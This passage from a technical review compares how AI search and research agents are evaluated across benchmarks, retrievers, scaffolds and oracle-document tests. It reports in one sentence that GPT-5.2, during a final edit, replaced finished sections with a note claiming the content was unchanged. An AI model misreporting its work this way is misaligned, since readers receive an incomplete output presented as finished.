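Chen and colleagues varied how much some models reasoned before acting by changing their reasoning effort setting. With the embedding retriever, the small open model gpt-oss-20B scored 13.4% at low effort and 34.6% at high effort. Its searches rose from about 2 to 24 per question, and its evidence recall rose from 17.4% to 49.3%. The setting therefore changed the model's planning a great deal, mainly by making it continue searching. At medium effort, gpt-oss-20B scored 29.9%, higher than the 24.9% that the much larger gpt-oss-120B scored at low effort. Comparisons between models are therefore very hard to interpret without their effort settings.

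More searching doesn't fully make up for a weaker model, though. At high effort, gpt-oss-20B retrieved more of the evidence than gpt-oss-120B did at medium effort (49.3% vs. 43.5%), but its accuracy on the questions was three percentage points lower.

Adding a tool that opens documents in full, beyond the 512-token limit, raised GPT-4.1's score from 35.4% to 43.6%, although it opened fewer than two documents per question. Qwen3-32B gained only 1.3 points because it opened a document on about one question in four. GPT-4.1 improved even more, to 47.1%, when a second model re-sorted the top 20 search results before GPT-4.1 saw them.

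Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, redesigned the interface around BM25. They adjusted the formula for long documents and had each search store a ranking of up to 1,000 results. The agent first sees five excerpts and can then browse further down the list or read documents piece by piece. GPT-5's score with BM25 rose from 58.3% to 74.6%, slightly above its score with the embedding retriever in the original interface.

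GPT-5 saw excerpts from 62.7% of the evidence documents in the new interface, almost the same share as in the old one, so the gain probably came more from reading more of each relevant document than from finding more evidence. A model that looked weak at reasoning in the original results may have been reading only the first page of a long report. Hsu and colleagues report that the stored rankings contained 90.5% of the evidence, but that figure includes documents far down the list that GPT-5 never looked at, so it isn't comparable with the recall in the table above.

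Search limits can favour some models too. Hsu and colleagues limited each question to five minutes of real time instead of capping the number of searches. This suits a study of products that have to answer quickly, but a model on slow servers gets fewer searches than an equally good one on fast servers.

### Scores in 2026

Much of the public leaderboard for BrowseComp-Plus doesn't compare models on the same search tool. Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard* accepts results by email from anyone who names a model and a retriever. As of February 2026, the top score in Tevatron's results file was 80.0%, from the small model GPT-5-mini using the submitter's own search system. GPT-5 had reached 78.4% with another company's search product. The file lists gpt-oss-120B at high effort with BM25 twice, at 29.2% and 43.6%. The model averaged 46.5 searches per question in the higher-scoring run and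 19.5 in the other. The scaffold column is blank, so the file doesn't show what changed between the two runs.

The choice of judge affects scores less. GPT-5's original BM25 answers scored 55.9% when GPT-4.1 graded them and 57.6% when Qwen3-32B did. Tevatron now prefers Qwen3-32B because anyone can keep a copy of it. Hsu and colleagues graded the same answers with a third model and got 58.3%.

Newer models score much higher. GPT-5.5 reached 83.1% with Hsu and colleagues' BM25 interface, and GPT-5.4 reached 94.9% in *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, November 2026). That study ran three models in three scaffolds, all of which searched the same index of passages made with the same embedding model.

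| Model | Tongyi DeepResearch scaffold (%) | OpenResearcher scaffold (%) | CORE scaffold (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.7 | 91.5 | 94.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7 | 80.7 | 87.1 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B | 65.7 | 79.9 | 80.1 |

The Tongyi DeepResearch scaffold has a second model summarise pages for the agent, while OpenResearcher lets the agent open pages and search them for words. CORE returns only the most relevant snippet of each passage and leaves out snippets the agent has already seen. It also reranks the results with a second retrieval model, so part of its advantage comes from better retrieval.

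Comparing the other two scaffolds avoids that complication, and the gap between the models still varies widely. Qwen3.8-27B leads Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B by 12 points in one and by less than a point in the other. Tongyi's model did worst in the scaffold that its own developers designed. A fair comparison of models has to fix the scaffold as strictly as the retriever, and the size of the gap may hold only for that scaffold.

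GPT-5.4 scored 94.9%, missing 42 of the 830 questions, and some of those 42 may have faulty answers or labels. This scaffold therefore leaves little room to separate stronger models. A weaker interface would spread the scores out again, but partly because it would test how models cope with a poor tool.

Later studies have also changed the search tool or the corpus while keeping the benchmark's name. *HybridResearcher* (2026) combines its own retrieval system with a tool for fetching full documents and allows up to 300 turns. *RIVO* (2026) adds 30,206 documents to the corpus. Both changes are reasonable for the studies' purposes, but neither study's scores can be ranked with the original results.

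### A corpus 98 times as large

A corpus of 100,000 documents is tiny beside the web, and its builders collected all of it with these questions in mind. To check whether size matters, Chen and colleagues added a large sample of educational web pages, bringing the total to 9,771,311 documents. The 2025 paper describes the enlarged corpus as "roughly 10 times larger than the original", but it is about 98 times the size. The 2026 version omits this comparison.

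| Model | Retriever | Original corpus (%) | Enlarged corpus (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | BM25 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 10.4 | 7.1 |
| Search-R1-32B | BM25 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Search-R1-32B | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 10.4 | 8.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the larger corpus doesn't change the ranking of retrievers or agents. The embedding retriever stays ahead of BM25, but for Qwen3-32B its lead shrinks from 6.9 points to 1.7. BM25 may have improved because a larger collection gives it better estimates of which words are rare.

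The bigger weakness is that the test used the two weakest agents in the study. They made fewer than two searches per question, so we can learn little from the test about a model that searches more than 20 times. Such a model might recover from a page of irrelevant results by rewording its query, or the extra distractors might hurt its performance more because they appear in every search.

*CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) later tested stronger models on a collection that was not built around the questions. It paired 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions with ClimbMix, a set of 553 million documents that NVIDIA assembled for training language models. With BM25 and a tool for reading documents, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 85.0% of the questions, compared with 27.5% for Gemma 4 31B and 16.3% for Qwen 3.5 9B. The models still differed widely at this scale, but a large part of Sol's lead comes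 from knowledge stored in the model, because it answered 52.5% without search, compared with 16.3% for Gemma and 5.0% for Qwen.

Corpus size isn't the only influence on these scores, because the researchers kept a question only if ClimbMix supported every fact in it, and they edited more than half of the 80 to make them fit. Vuong and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on an earlier set of 57 questions using the same collection. It scored between 50.9% and 68.4%, depending on the scaffold. CORE led OpenResearcher by 12.3 points on those questions, or seven answers, compared with 3.5 points on the original benchmark. The difference suggests that the interface matters more when evidence is hard to find, but 57 questions is a small sample.

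### Web snapshots and shared literature tools

A tester can use a fixed snapshot of a large part of the web instead of building a corpus around the questions. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) offers researchers a free search service over two such snapshots. One contains about 87 million frequently visited English pages collected in 2022, and the other has more than 180 million pages from a crawl in late 2024. An embedding retriever ranks the pages, and the same query returns the same ranking each time.

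The service has one command for searching and another for fetching a page as it stood when the snapshot was taken. The second helps graders check citations, because the live page may have changed since the snapshot. A grader who sees only the live page may not find the sentence that supported the agent's claim, and may wrongly blame the agent.

Ning and colleagues used an LLM judge to evaluate reports on questions from real search logs, with the pages that users had clicked on as a guide to what a good report should cover. Clicks are a weaker standard than the evidence labels in BrowseComp-Plus, since people don't open every useful page and sometimes open useless ones. Existing research systems wrote reports of about the same quality with the researchers' own search service as with commercial search, so the service is a practical substitute. But each system kept its own scaffold, so differences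 between systems can't be attributed to the models alone.

For literature reviews, AstaBench, from the Allen Institute for AI, comes closest to this kind of comparison. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) argue that without shared search tools, nobody can tell whether a winning agent is more capable or just has access to better sources. AstaBench has 11 benchmarks and more than 2,400 problems. Its literature tasks include finding papers, answering questions about them and writing long answers with sources, and all agents can use the same tools to search a large collection of scientific papers.

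These tools allow more kinds of plan than a single search box does. An agent can look up an author's papers, search for passages, or find the papers that cite a given paper. A researcher reviewing the street-tree literature would probably do all of these, but BrowseComp-Plus can't measure how well a model follows citations.

Each literature search task also has a cut-off date, and the tools hide any paper from that date onwards. For the benchmark of long computer-science answers, the date is 1 May 2025. This stops a model tested a year later from finding papers that were not available to earlier models, including papers that discuss the benchmark. A date limit is looser than a frozen corpus, because the operator could still change how results are ranked or add older papers. It also doesn't remove later papers from a model's training data, so a newer model may still know about later developments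 in the field.

In one task, the agent builds a table comparing a given set of papers, and its tools search only within those papers. The agent therefore doesn't have to find the literature, but it still has to find the right passages. In 2025, Bragg and colleagues evaluated 57 agents of 22 designs and concluded that AI was still far from solving research assistance as a whole. Their leaderboard records each agent's cost and whether it used the standard tools, so readers can set aside results from agents with their own search tools.

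### Biases of a fixed tool

Giving every model the same tool makes a comparison consistent, but the tool may still suit some models better than others. In BrowseComp-Plus, the first source of bias is that o3, one of the models tested, also proposed the evidence. The test leaves out questions for which o3 found nothing usable, and the evidence for the rest tends to follow the route o3 took. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour pages that o3 finds easily, although the students replaced many of them. Nobody has measured how much o3 benefits, or whether other OpenAI models do.

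This bias matters especially for tests of planning. An agent might try to find the bread paper by going through lists of food scientists at universities in West Bengal. This could work on the web, but if those lists are not among the 100,195 documents, the agent finds nothing and appears to have planned badly. The distractors only partly help, because they come from GPT-4o's way of splitting up the question. A corpus built independently of the questions, such as ClimbMix or a web snapshot, is fairer to agents with unusual plans.

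Unlabelled evidence affects recall more than accuracy. The students labelled the pages they checked, but other documents in the corpus may support the same facts, and an agent gets no credit for finding those. This may partly explain an odd pair of entries in Tevatron's file. GPT-5 scored 74.1% with 80.3% recall in one run and 78.4% with only 48.9% recall in another, using the same company's search product. The two submitters may also have logged retrieved documents differently.

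In CMASS, document recall can be a poor measure of whether an agent has found the information it needs. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found an average of 143 relevant documents for each of the 80 questions, but many were duplicates or repeated the same facts. GPT-6.1 Sol retrieved only 12.1% of these documents and still answered 85.0% of the questions. The researchers therefore also split each question into its separate facts and counted how many had support in at least one retrieved document. This measure, on which Sol scored 75.5%, is a far better guide to whether an agent has found enough.

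The relevance labels are biased toward the three tested agents, because the pages those agents retrieved were also checked to find more relevant documents. An agent tested later with a different retriever may find good pages that nobody has judged, and these will count as irrelevant. Judging each new agent's results as well would reduce the bias, but earlier recall scores would need recalculating each time.

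## Testing reasoning on documents supplied to the model

A model given oracle documents instead of a search tool still has to read them, connect the facts and answer, but it doesn't have to write queries or decide when to stop searching. Chen and colleagues ran this oracle test on BrowseComp-Plus with two of the models they had also tested as search agents.

| Model | Search with BM25 (%) | Search with the embedding retriever (%) | Evidence documents supplied (%) |
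|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 83.3 |
| Gap (percentage points) | 11.1 | 25.1 | 10.2 |

The gap between GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B shrinks from 25 points with the embedding retriever to 10 when the models are given the evidence. Part of the remaining gap arises because the documents for 50 of the 830 questions didn't fit into Qwen3-32B's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Qwen3-32B answered about 89% of the other questions correctly, roughly five points below GPT-4.1's overall score. Annotators checked the 54 questions that GPT-4.1 missed and confirmed that the documents were sufficient to answer them.

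Chen and colleagues conclude that open models can use evidence almost as well as commercial ones and fall behind mainly when they have to alternate between reasoning and searching. This is consistent with the finding that Qwen3-32B searches less than once per question on average.

### What the smaller gap shows about planning

Supplying the evidence, as the oracle test does, narrows the gap between GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, but by less than the fall from 25 percentage points to 10 suggests. Percentage points are a poor measure here because two scores can't differ much when both are near 0% or 100%. With BM25, the models are only 11 points apart, about the same as in the oracle test, but only because both get most questions wrong. Odds (correct answers divided by wrong ones) allow a fairer comparison. GPT-4.1's odds of a correct answer are 4.7 times Qwen3-32B's with either retriever, and 2.9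 times with the evidence supplied.

The missing 15 points still shouldn't be attributed to planning, because the oracle test does more than remove the need to search. The search agents received only the opening of each document, mixed with distractors, while the oracle test supplied only the evidence documents.

Supplying documents also reduces the reasoning a model has to do. In the bread-making question, only one of the three evidence documents is a publication, so a model could copy its title without checking anything about West Bengal. Many questions probably have shortcuts like this, since nearly half of the evidence documents contain the final answer. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reused the benchmark to test a new way of publishing web pages for AI systems. It reports a median of two documents per question that repeat the answer, and a maximum of ten.

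If a model answers 93% of questions correctly when given the evidence (its oracle score) but only 35% when it has to search, its ability to draw the final conclusion isn't the main obstacle. The obstacle could be poor queries, a weak retriever, truncated text or distractors.

### Supplying evidence to an agent that can still search

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested some of these possibilities separately. They took BrowseComp-Plus questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory and gave the model up to 3,000 words of passages that always included the answer. Three of the four open-weight models then answered 94% to 97% of their questions correctly, and NVIDIA's small Nemotron-3-Nano answered 73% correctly.

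On a smaller set of questions, the researchers put decisive passages into the context of two of these models and also let them search. Qwen3.5-35B answered correctly in 44 of 50 runs, about as often as with the same passages and no search tool. Nemotron answered correctly in only 21 of 52 runs, compared with 93 of 104 without the tool. In 19 runs, it searched until it reached its 20-round limit and returned no answer. The scoring program also rejected four of its correct answers because they were in bold type. Knowing when to stop searching is part of planning, and a test that removes the search tool can't detect this failure.

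In other runs, the researchers let the agents search but placed a gold page at the top of the first results. The agents opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of these runs. Placing the page raised Qwen3.5's accuracy by 22 points over ordinary search, while putting the passages in its context raised it by 57. Nemotron gained 10 and 26 points, respectively. These figures are imprecise because each model had only about 25 questions, but they suggest that more than half of the benefit of oracle documents comes from sparing the agent the work of opening a good search result and finding the right passage in it.

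*CoSearch* (2026) uses a design between ordinary search and oracle documents. Each time the agent searches, software looks through a longer list of candidates and moves any document that contains the answer to the top. The agent then plans its next query from the improved results. A query that retrieves no document containing the answer gets no help, so the design still tests planning. However, the software does not move up documents that supply only an intermediate step, which matter a great deal in questions with several steps.

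An oracle test usually starts with a fresh prompt, whereas a search agent has often formed a hypothesis by the time it finds the evidence. Pagadala and colleagues simulated this by inserting the model's own earlier wrong answer into the conversation before the passages. When the inserted text stated that answer confidently, Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73% to 57%, while the other three models lost two points or less. When a user instead claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, Nemotron's accuracy fell to 40% and gpt-oss-120b's fell from 95% to 82%. Nemotron mostly repeated the wrong answer, while gpt-oss-120b more often declined to answer. A model can therefore pass an ordinary oracle test and still fail to correct itself during a search.

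### DeR2's four conditions

BrowseComp-Plus can't test much reasoning in this way because its documents so often state the answer. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) built DeR2 to avoid this problem in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*. DeR2's questions come from theoretical research papers, and its documents contain the ideas needed to derive the answer but not the answer itself.

The researchers recruited 81 doctoral students at leading Chinese universities, who earned 2,500 yuan per question. Each student chose a theoretical paper in their own field, published between 2023 and 2025, and wrote a question about its main result, with a short answer. The student also listed every concept, theorem or formula needed to reach the answer and wrote out the reasoning step by step.

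To screen the questions, the students gave each one to a model without internet access, such as DeepSeek-R1-0528 or ByteDance's Doubao. Given only the question, the model had to fail all three attempts. This was meant to exclude questions that models could answer from memory. When also given the list of concepts, the model had to succeed at least once and fail at least once in three attempts. This was meant to show that the concepts made the question solvable but not trivial.

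The students then collected documents, starting from the source paper's reference list. Each concept had to appear in at least one relevant document. The students also added distractor documents on the same topic that contained none of the concepts, and checked that no document revealed the answer. Questions have 6.5 documents on average. A reviewer repeated the difficulty test and checked the documents again.

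Ying and colleagues tested 14 models on the same questions in four conditions.

| Condition | Supplied with the question | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Average of 14 models |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Instruction-only | Nothing | 65.8 | 64.2 | 55.9 |
| Concepts-only | The needed concepts | 83.8 | 80.9 | 75.4 |
| Related-only | The relevant documents | 71.4 | 68.3 | 62.9 |
| Full-set | The relevant documents and distractors | 71.1 | 53.7 | 51.2 |

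The concepts-only condition comes closest to testing reasoning alone, since the model doesn't have to find anything in a document, but it is still hard. One question asks how many equations a method from algebraic geometry produces for three rearrangements of the numbers 1 to 4. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the definitions and theorem needed to set up the equations. Instead of using them, it made up a rule of counting the places in each rearrangement where a number is followed by a smaller one and adding up the counts. This gave 4, but the correct answer is 7.

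### Losses between conditions

The differences between the conditions give three losses. With the average scores, they are:

knowledge loss = concepts-only − instruction-only = 75.4 − 55.9 = 19.5

extraction loss = concepts-only − related-only = 75.4 − 62.9 = 12.5

noise loss = related-only − full-set = 62.9 − 51.2 = 11.7

Ying and colleagues use "retrieval loss" for two different quantities. The first would be more clearly called "extraction loss". The second, defined later in the paper, is the concepts-only score minus the full-set score, which equals the sum of the extraction and noise losses and averages 24.2 points. The project's website, ByteDance's *DeR² Sandbox* (2026), gives both definitions. Neither quantity measures retrieval in the usual sense, because the models never search a corpus. A DeR2 retrieval loss quoted without its formula is ambiguous, since one figure is about twice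 the other.

Extraction loss and noise loss are more useful separately than combined. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro have almost the same extraction loss, at 12.4 and 12.6 points, but their noise losses are 0.3 and 14.6. The second definition of retrieval loss combines the two, giving 12.7 points for GPT-5.2 and 27.2 for Gemini 3 Pro. That makes Gemini look much worse at getting information out of documents, even though nearly all of the difference is noise loss.

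Twelve of the 14 models scored lower with the full set of documents than with no documents. The drop was 10.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro but only 0.3 for Doubao 1.8. Ying and colleagues think the documents make a model abandon a workable line of reasoning from its own knowledge without establishing a new one based on the evidence, which may well happen. A general weakness of Google's models can't explain Gemini 3 Pro's drop, because the smaller Gemini 3 Flash scored 66.0 with the full set, 1.2 points more than with the relevant documents alone and 12.3 more than Gemini 3 Pro.

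### Checks on the design

The screening was supposed to remove questions that models could answer unaided, yet the average score without help is 55.9. Later models may be better, or may have been trained on the source papers. The screening also relied on only three failed attempts, so a question that a model solves one time in five had a 51% chance of being kept.

The scoring probably matters at least as much. Doubao 1.6 graded the answers, and its instructions allow partial credit in steps of a quarter. An answer earns half a point if it captures the core idea but has noticeable errors, and the grade also depends on the quality of the reasoning. A model could therefore score 50 without getting any question fully right. Ying and colleagues call the result "accuracy", but an average of 55.9 doesn't mean that the models solved 56% of the questions. Doubao 1.6 itself scored 50.6 unaided, although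 the students had used a Doubao model for some of the screening. That score is hard to explain by progress between models alone.

Another measurement in the paper raises doubts about how much the models used the documents. Doubao 1.6 checked the reasoning of five models for the required concepts. It found about 28% of them in the instruction-only condition and in both conditions with documents. The share rose to 69% when the models received the list of concepts. Either the models got little from the documents, or they often reached their answers by a route that the students had not written down, in which case some of the "needed" concepts were not strictly necessary.

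Truncation could account for part of the extraction loss. Software cut texts longer than 30,000 characters to their first and last 15,000, removing the middle, where theoretical papers often put the derivation. In one published failure, Gemini 3 Pro had to find a black hole solution in a theory with an added matter field. It flagged the derivation as missing from the paper it had opened and pieced together a formula from a later section, but its answer left out a term for electric charge. Gemini was working from incomplete evidence, though the missing text may not have been decisive, because the question mentions the matter field and Gemini did not account for it.

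Truncation may also inflate the noise loss, depending on how the software applied the limit. The prompts include an instruction to open files one at a time, which suggests a separate limit for each document. In that case, the relevant documents would lose the same text with or without distractors. If the limit applied to all the documents together, adding distractors would push out evidence, and the effect of missing evidence would be mistaken for distraction.

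Opening files one at a time also reintroduces some planning, because the model sees a list of file names and must choose which to read and when to stop. A model that stops after two of seven files may lose points in the full-set condition because it chose the wrong files, even if it reasons well about what it reads. The low full-set scores may also partly reflect caution, since the prompt used with documents tells the model not to guess and to answer only once it is confident, while the prompt for the question alone has no such warning. Comparing related-only with full-set avoids this problem because both use the same prompt.

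*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem of different instructions by using the same answer format and scoring method in four conditions: no evidence, retrieved evidence, oracle evidence and the full context. It treats the oracle score as a reference point and not as a ceiling, because text surrounding the labelled evidence sometimes helps. This may be why Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher with distractors, or the difference may be chance.

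### How much harm distractors do

Other experiments confirm that irrelevant text in the prompt can seriously hurt performance, though how much varies widely between models and tasks. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added one of three kinds of irrelevant text to 11 existing benchmarks: a random document, an unrelated chat history, or a hard negative written by a language model.

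On MultihopRAG, which requires evidence from several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84% with clean input, 81% with a random document and 33% with a hard negative. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell only from 77% to 72% with hard negatives. On SealQA, another question-answering test, Gemini lost less than two points and gpt-oss lost 23, so one dataset is not enough to show which model resists distraction better.

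The study's headline drop of up to 80% comes from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and is calculated with a harmonic mean, a kind of average that falls sharply if any one score is close to zero. This model's score on one customer-service task fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. An ordinary average of the same 11 results still drops by about 45%.

Lee and colleagues also gave models tools, such as a retriever and a calculator. These agents did better than the plain models on clean input and worse on noisy input. The researchers suggest that agents rely on whatever a tool returns and carry early mistakes into later steps. If so, a test on supplied documents may underestimate how much distractors harm a working agent, because the model being tested reads the distractors only once and can't send new queries based on them.

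Poor evidence can hurt a strong model too. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to judge 63 claims from the AVeriTeC dataset, using the same prompt but different evidence. Opus got 51 right with no evidence, 24 with the results of a simple keyword-based retriever and 55 with the correct evidence. The study attributes the drop to retrieval, since only the evidence changed. But Opus judged most of the claims correctly with no evidence, so a model that could recognise and ignore poor evidence would have lost much less. On 55 claims about climate, the same retriever reduced the number of correct judgements by only five, so the size of the effect again depends on the data.

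A single document may be enough to mislead an agent if it is plausible and contradicts the truth. *DRNOISE* (2026) found that deep research agents accepted such documents, sometimes even after retrieving decisive evidence against them. Stronger verification and easier access to the true evidence recovered much, but not all, of the lost performance. DeR2's distractors lack the needed concepts but don't have to contradict them, so a model with a low noise loss on DeR2 may still be misled by a false document.

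### Newer models on long documents

In *VELD-QA*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models under similar conditions. They hired people to write 15,000 questions about charts, tables and page layouts in real PDF files, and to mark the pages that contain the evidence. They then tested nine models on 1,452 of the questions. The results for four of these models follow, with partly correct answers counting half.

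| Model | Question only (%) | Evidence pages (%) | Top three retrieved pages (%) | Whole document (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 81.7 | 74.9 | 79.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9 | 80.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 74.0 | 59.4 | 56.0 |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 13.2 | 73.9 | 66.4 | 53.2 |

All nine models did far better with the whole document than with the question alone, the opposite of the usual result on DeR2. This is probably because these questions ask about facts in a particular file, which a model can rarely work out for itself. A model can often reason about a DeR2 question without documents, and adding them may disrupt that reasoning.

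Extra pages still lower scores, but much less for the strongest models. When models received the whole document instead of only the evidence pages, scores fell by 2.6 points for Opus 5.5 and by 20.7 points for Meta's MUSE Glimmer. The drop on long documents is larger than these figures, because many of the chart questions concern a single page, for which the two conditions are the same. Some of the drop may also come from the software, which split documents of more than eight pages into batches and had the model combine its findings afterwards.

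The retrieved pages sometimes leave out evidence, so the results in that column reflect both missing evidence and distraction. To isolate the effect of distraction, Sourati and colleagues looked at cases where the retriever had found every evidence page. In those cases, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost little, while the Gemini 2.5 models lost a lot and often cited the right page but took the wrong number from it.

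Even with only the right pages, no model scored above 82%, and much of the remaining difficulty is in reading the page. On tables from financial reports, GPT-5.4 scored 27.7% with the evidence pages and 68.5% when it also had a human transcription of the tables. The pages already contained those numbers, so in an oracle test without the transcription, these failures would have looked like reasoning errors. *DocScope* (2026) gave four models the right pages and then the location of the evidence on each page, and also identified extracting facts as the main bottleneck. A tester who wants to know whether a model can reason about the street-tree studies should therefore give it their results tables as plain text along with the original pages.

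## Testing review writing from a supplied reference list

A tester can't mark a literature review against a short answer, as in BrowseComp-Plus and DeR2, because many different reviews of the same topic can be good. One specialist on street trees might arrange the studies by climate and another by research method, and each might leave out papers that the other includes. The grader has to judge whether the writer chose the findings that matter, arranged them sensibly and cited sources that support them. If the agent also did its own searching, a missing finding could mean that the agent never found the paper, or that it read the paper and left the finding out.

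To test review writing apart from search, a tester can give the model the papers in a published review's reference list and ask it to write a new review on the same topic.

### Checklists made from published surveys

*DeepSynth-Eval* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned 96 published surveys, most of them in computer science, into tests of this kind. A language model read each survey's title and abstract and wrote the request that the survey would answer. It then listed the survey's main topics and wrote checklist items for each one, such as a method or dataset that a good review should mention.

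Two good reviews may organise the same facts differently, so the researchers added instructions taken from the survey's own structure. One asks the model to sort methods for efficient reasoning into three named groups, and another asks for a table of datasets with their size and the source of their questions and answers. Separate "constraint" items check these parts of the review. The instructions make it possible to grade organisation, but they test whether a model can fill in an expert's scheme, which is easier than devising one.

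Six computer science specialists reviewed the 322 candidate tasks in two rounds, keeping 129 and then 96. They rejected tasks whose instructions revealed the checklist answers, and tasks with checklist items that meant nothing on their own, such as a tick from a table. The final tasks average 199.7 items each, with 128.2 general items and 71.5 constraint items.

A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, gives each item +1 if the review covers it correctly, 0 if the review omits it and −1 if the review gets it wrong. The items are in groups, and each group has a threshold at which the review earns full marks:

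group score = min(1, total points / threshold)

Suppose a group lists ten methods and has a threshold of 8. A review that describes seven methods correctly, gets one wrong and omits two has 7 − 1 = 6 points and scores 6/8 = 0.75. A review that describes only six, all correctly, also scores 0.75. A review that gets nine right and one wrong has 8 points and gets full marks. The final score is a weighted average over the groups.

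The threshold exists because even a good survey doesn't mention everything. Because of the penalty, a model below the threshold gains by including a point only if that point is more likely to be right than wrong. Since the formula has no lower limit, a group with more errors than correct items would score below zero.

To check the judge, the researchers had it mark the original surveys, which scored 96.1 out of 100. The judge therefore rarely misses an item that is present, at least in this easy case, where the checklists came from the surveys being marked. The test doesn't show whether the judge can match a point worded very differently or detect a subtle mistake.

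### Writing in one pass or from a plan

The reference papers for one task often run to more than a million words, too much for most models to read at once, so DeepSeek-V3.2 first summarised each paper. In the single-pass condition, a model received all the summaries and wrote the whole review in one go. In the plan-then-write condition, the model used the summaries to draft an outline. For each section, it then chose the most relevant papers, read their full text, took notes and wrote the section. Finally, it edited the whole review.

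| Model | Single pass: overall | Single pass: constraint | Single pass: precision (%) | Plan-then-write: overall | Plan-then-write: constraint | Plan-then-write: precision (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3 | 11.4 | 69.5 | 17.3 | 16.0 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.8 | 23.3 | 79.9 | 35.5 | 27.5 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.4 | 27.0 | 79.8 | 30.4 | 27.0 | 91.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.3 | 36.1 | 85.5 | 33.3 | 26.2 | 95.3 |

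With a plan, all four models scored 5 to 11 points higher overall and made fewer errors in what they mentioned. The reviews were mostly accurate, with precision above 90%, but their overall scores were between 17 and 36, mainly because they left out most of what the checklists required.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also conclude that the plan-then-write method helps models follow structural instructions, but their results support this only for the two Qwen models. DeepSeek-V3.2's constraint score didn't change, and GPT-5.2's fell by almost ten points. Some of GPT-5.2's problems came from the final edit, where it often replaced finished sections with a note that the content was unchanged from the draft. Excluding those failures raises its overall score to 37.0 on the remaining 59 tasks, but its constraint score on them is still only 28.4, so the notes don't seem to explain much of the fall. The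 size of the effect is uncertain without single-pass scores for the same 59 tasks.

The two conditions also differ in more than planning. The planning model could read full papers, while the single-pass model was given only summaries and could not report details they left out. Writing section by section probably also produces a longer review, which can cover more checklist items. To isolate the effect of planning, a tester would have to use the same notes and length limit in both conditions.

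An older study, *LitLLMs, LLMs for Literature Review* (Agarwal, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), separates the plan more cleanly. It split the task of writing a related-work section, where a paper discusses earlier research, into finding papers and writing about a given list of them. For the writing step, it compared models with no plan, with their own plan, and with a plan taken from the human-written text. A plan specified the number of sentences and words, and which sentence should cite which paper.

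GPT-4's ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with the human text, was 33.2 without a plan, 34.8 with its own plan and 37.2 with the human plan. For GPT-3.5 the scores were 29.7, 32.2 and 35.0, and for Llama 2 70B they were 28.9, 30.4 and 34.7. The models' own plans raised scores by between a quarter and a half as much as the human plan did. Some of the human plan's additional benefit is an artefact, because a review of the right length that cites papers in the right order will share more words with the original whether or not it is better. However, with plan-based prompts, the share of cases in which human graders found invented statements fell from 29.6% to 11.6% for GPT-4 and from 58.6% to 32.7% for Llama 2, in samples of fewer than 60 annotations each.

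The split also showed how much harder it was to find the papers. Searches with keywords written by a language model found less than 7% of the papers the human authors had cited, and the best combination of methods found 9.8%. These models are now old, but the design is still useful because a tester can change the plan while keeping the papers, prompt and writer the same.

### Commercial agents limited to the same sources

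Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tried to run complete commercial agents on 39 of their tasks. They gave each agent the web addresses of the survey's references and told it to use nothing else. They also told it to ignore anything published after the survey, so that it would not find and copy the survey itself.

| System | Precision (%) | Constraint | General | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 85.4 | 41.8 | 25.1 | 28.7 |
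| Doubao DeepResearch | 87.4 | 38.9 | 23.3 | 26.4 |
| OpenAI Agentic | 83.3 | 28.3 | 24.0 | 25.6 |

OpenAI's product scored about the same as GPT-5.2 writing in a single pass, but the comparison is rough because GPT-5.2's average covers all 96 tasks. The agents often cited only some of the permitted papers, and they failed to open or cite some that the checklist depended on. A list of permitted addresses is therefore a weaker control than oracle documents, because the agent still has to plan its reading.

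The researchers suggest that the extra rules about sources may also have burdened the agents and made their reports less detailed. The constraint scores don't fit this explanation very well, since the two DeepResearch products did better on the structural instructions than on general content. Incomplete reading seems the more likely cause.

### Related-work sections with oracle references

In *DeepScholar-Bench*, Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the same writing system with ordinary search and with the experts' references. The system had to write the related-work section of a recent research paper from the paper's abstract. The main set has 63 papers from April to June 2025, chosen to be newer than the main open model they tested. The human-written related-work sections cite an average of 23 sources.

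Their own system writes queries, filters and ranks the results, and then writes the section. In one experiment they changed only the system's retrieval tool, using three search services and two sets of oracle references. One set had all the important references, and the other had only those available on arxiv.org, a site for research papers. The table gives the results for a version that combines GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.

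| Source of papers | Organisation | Nugget coverage | Reference coverage | Document importance | Citation precision | Claim coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
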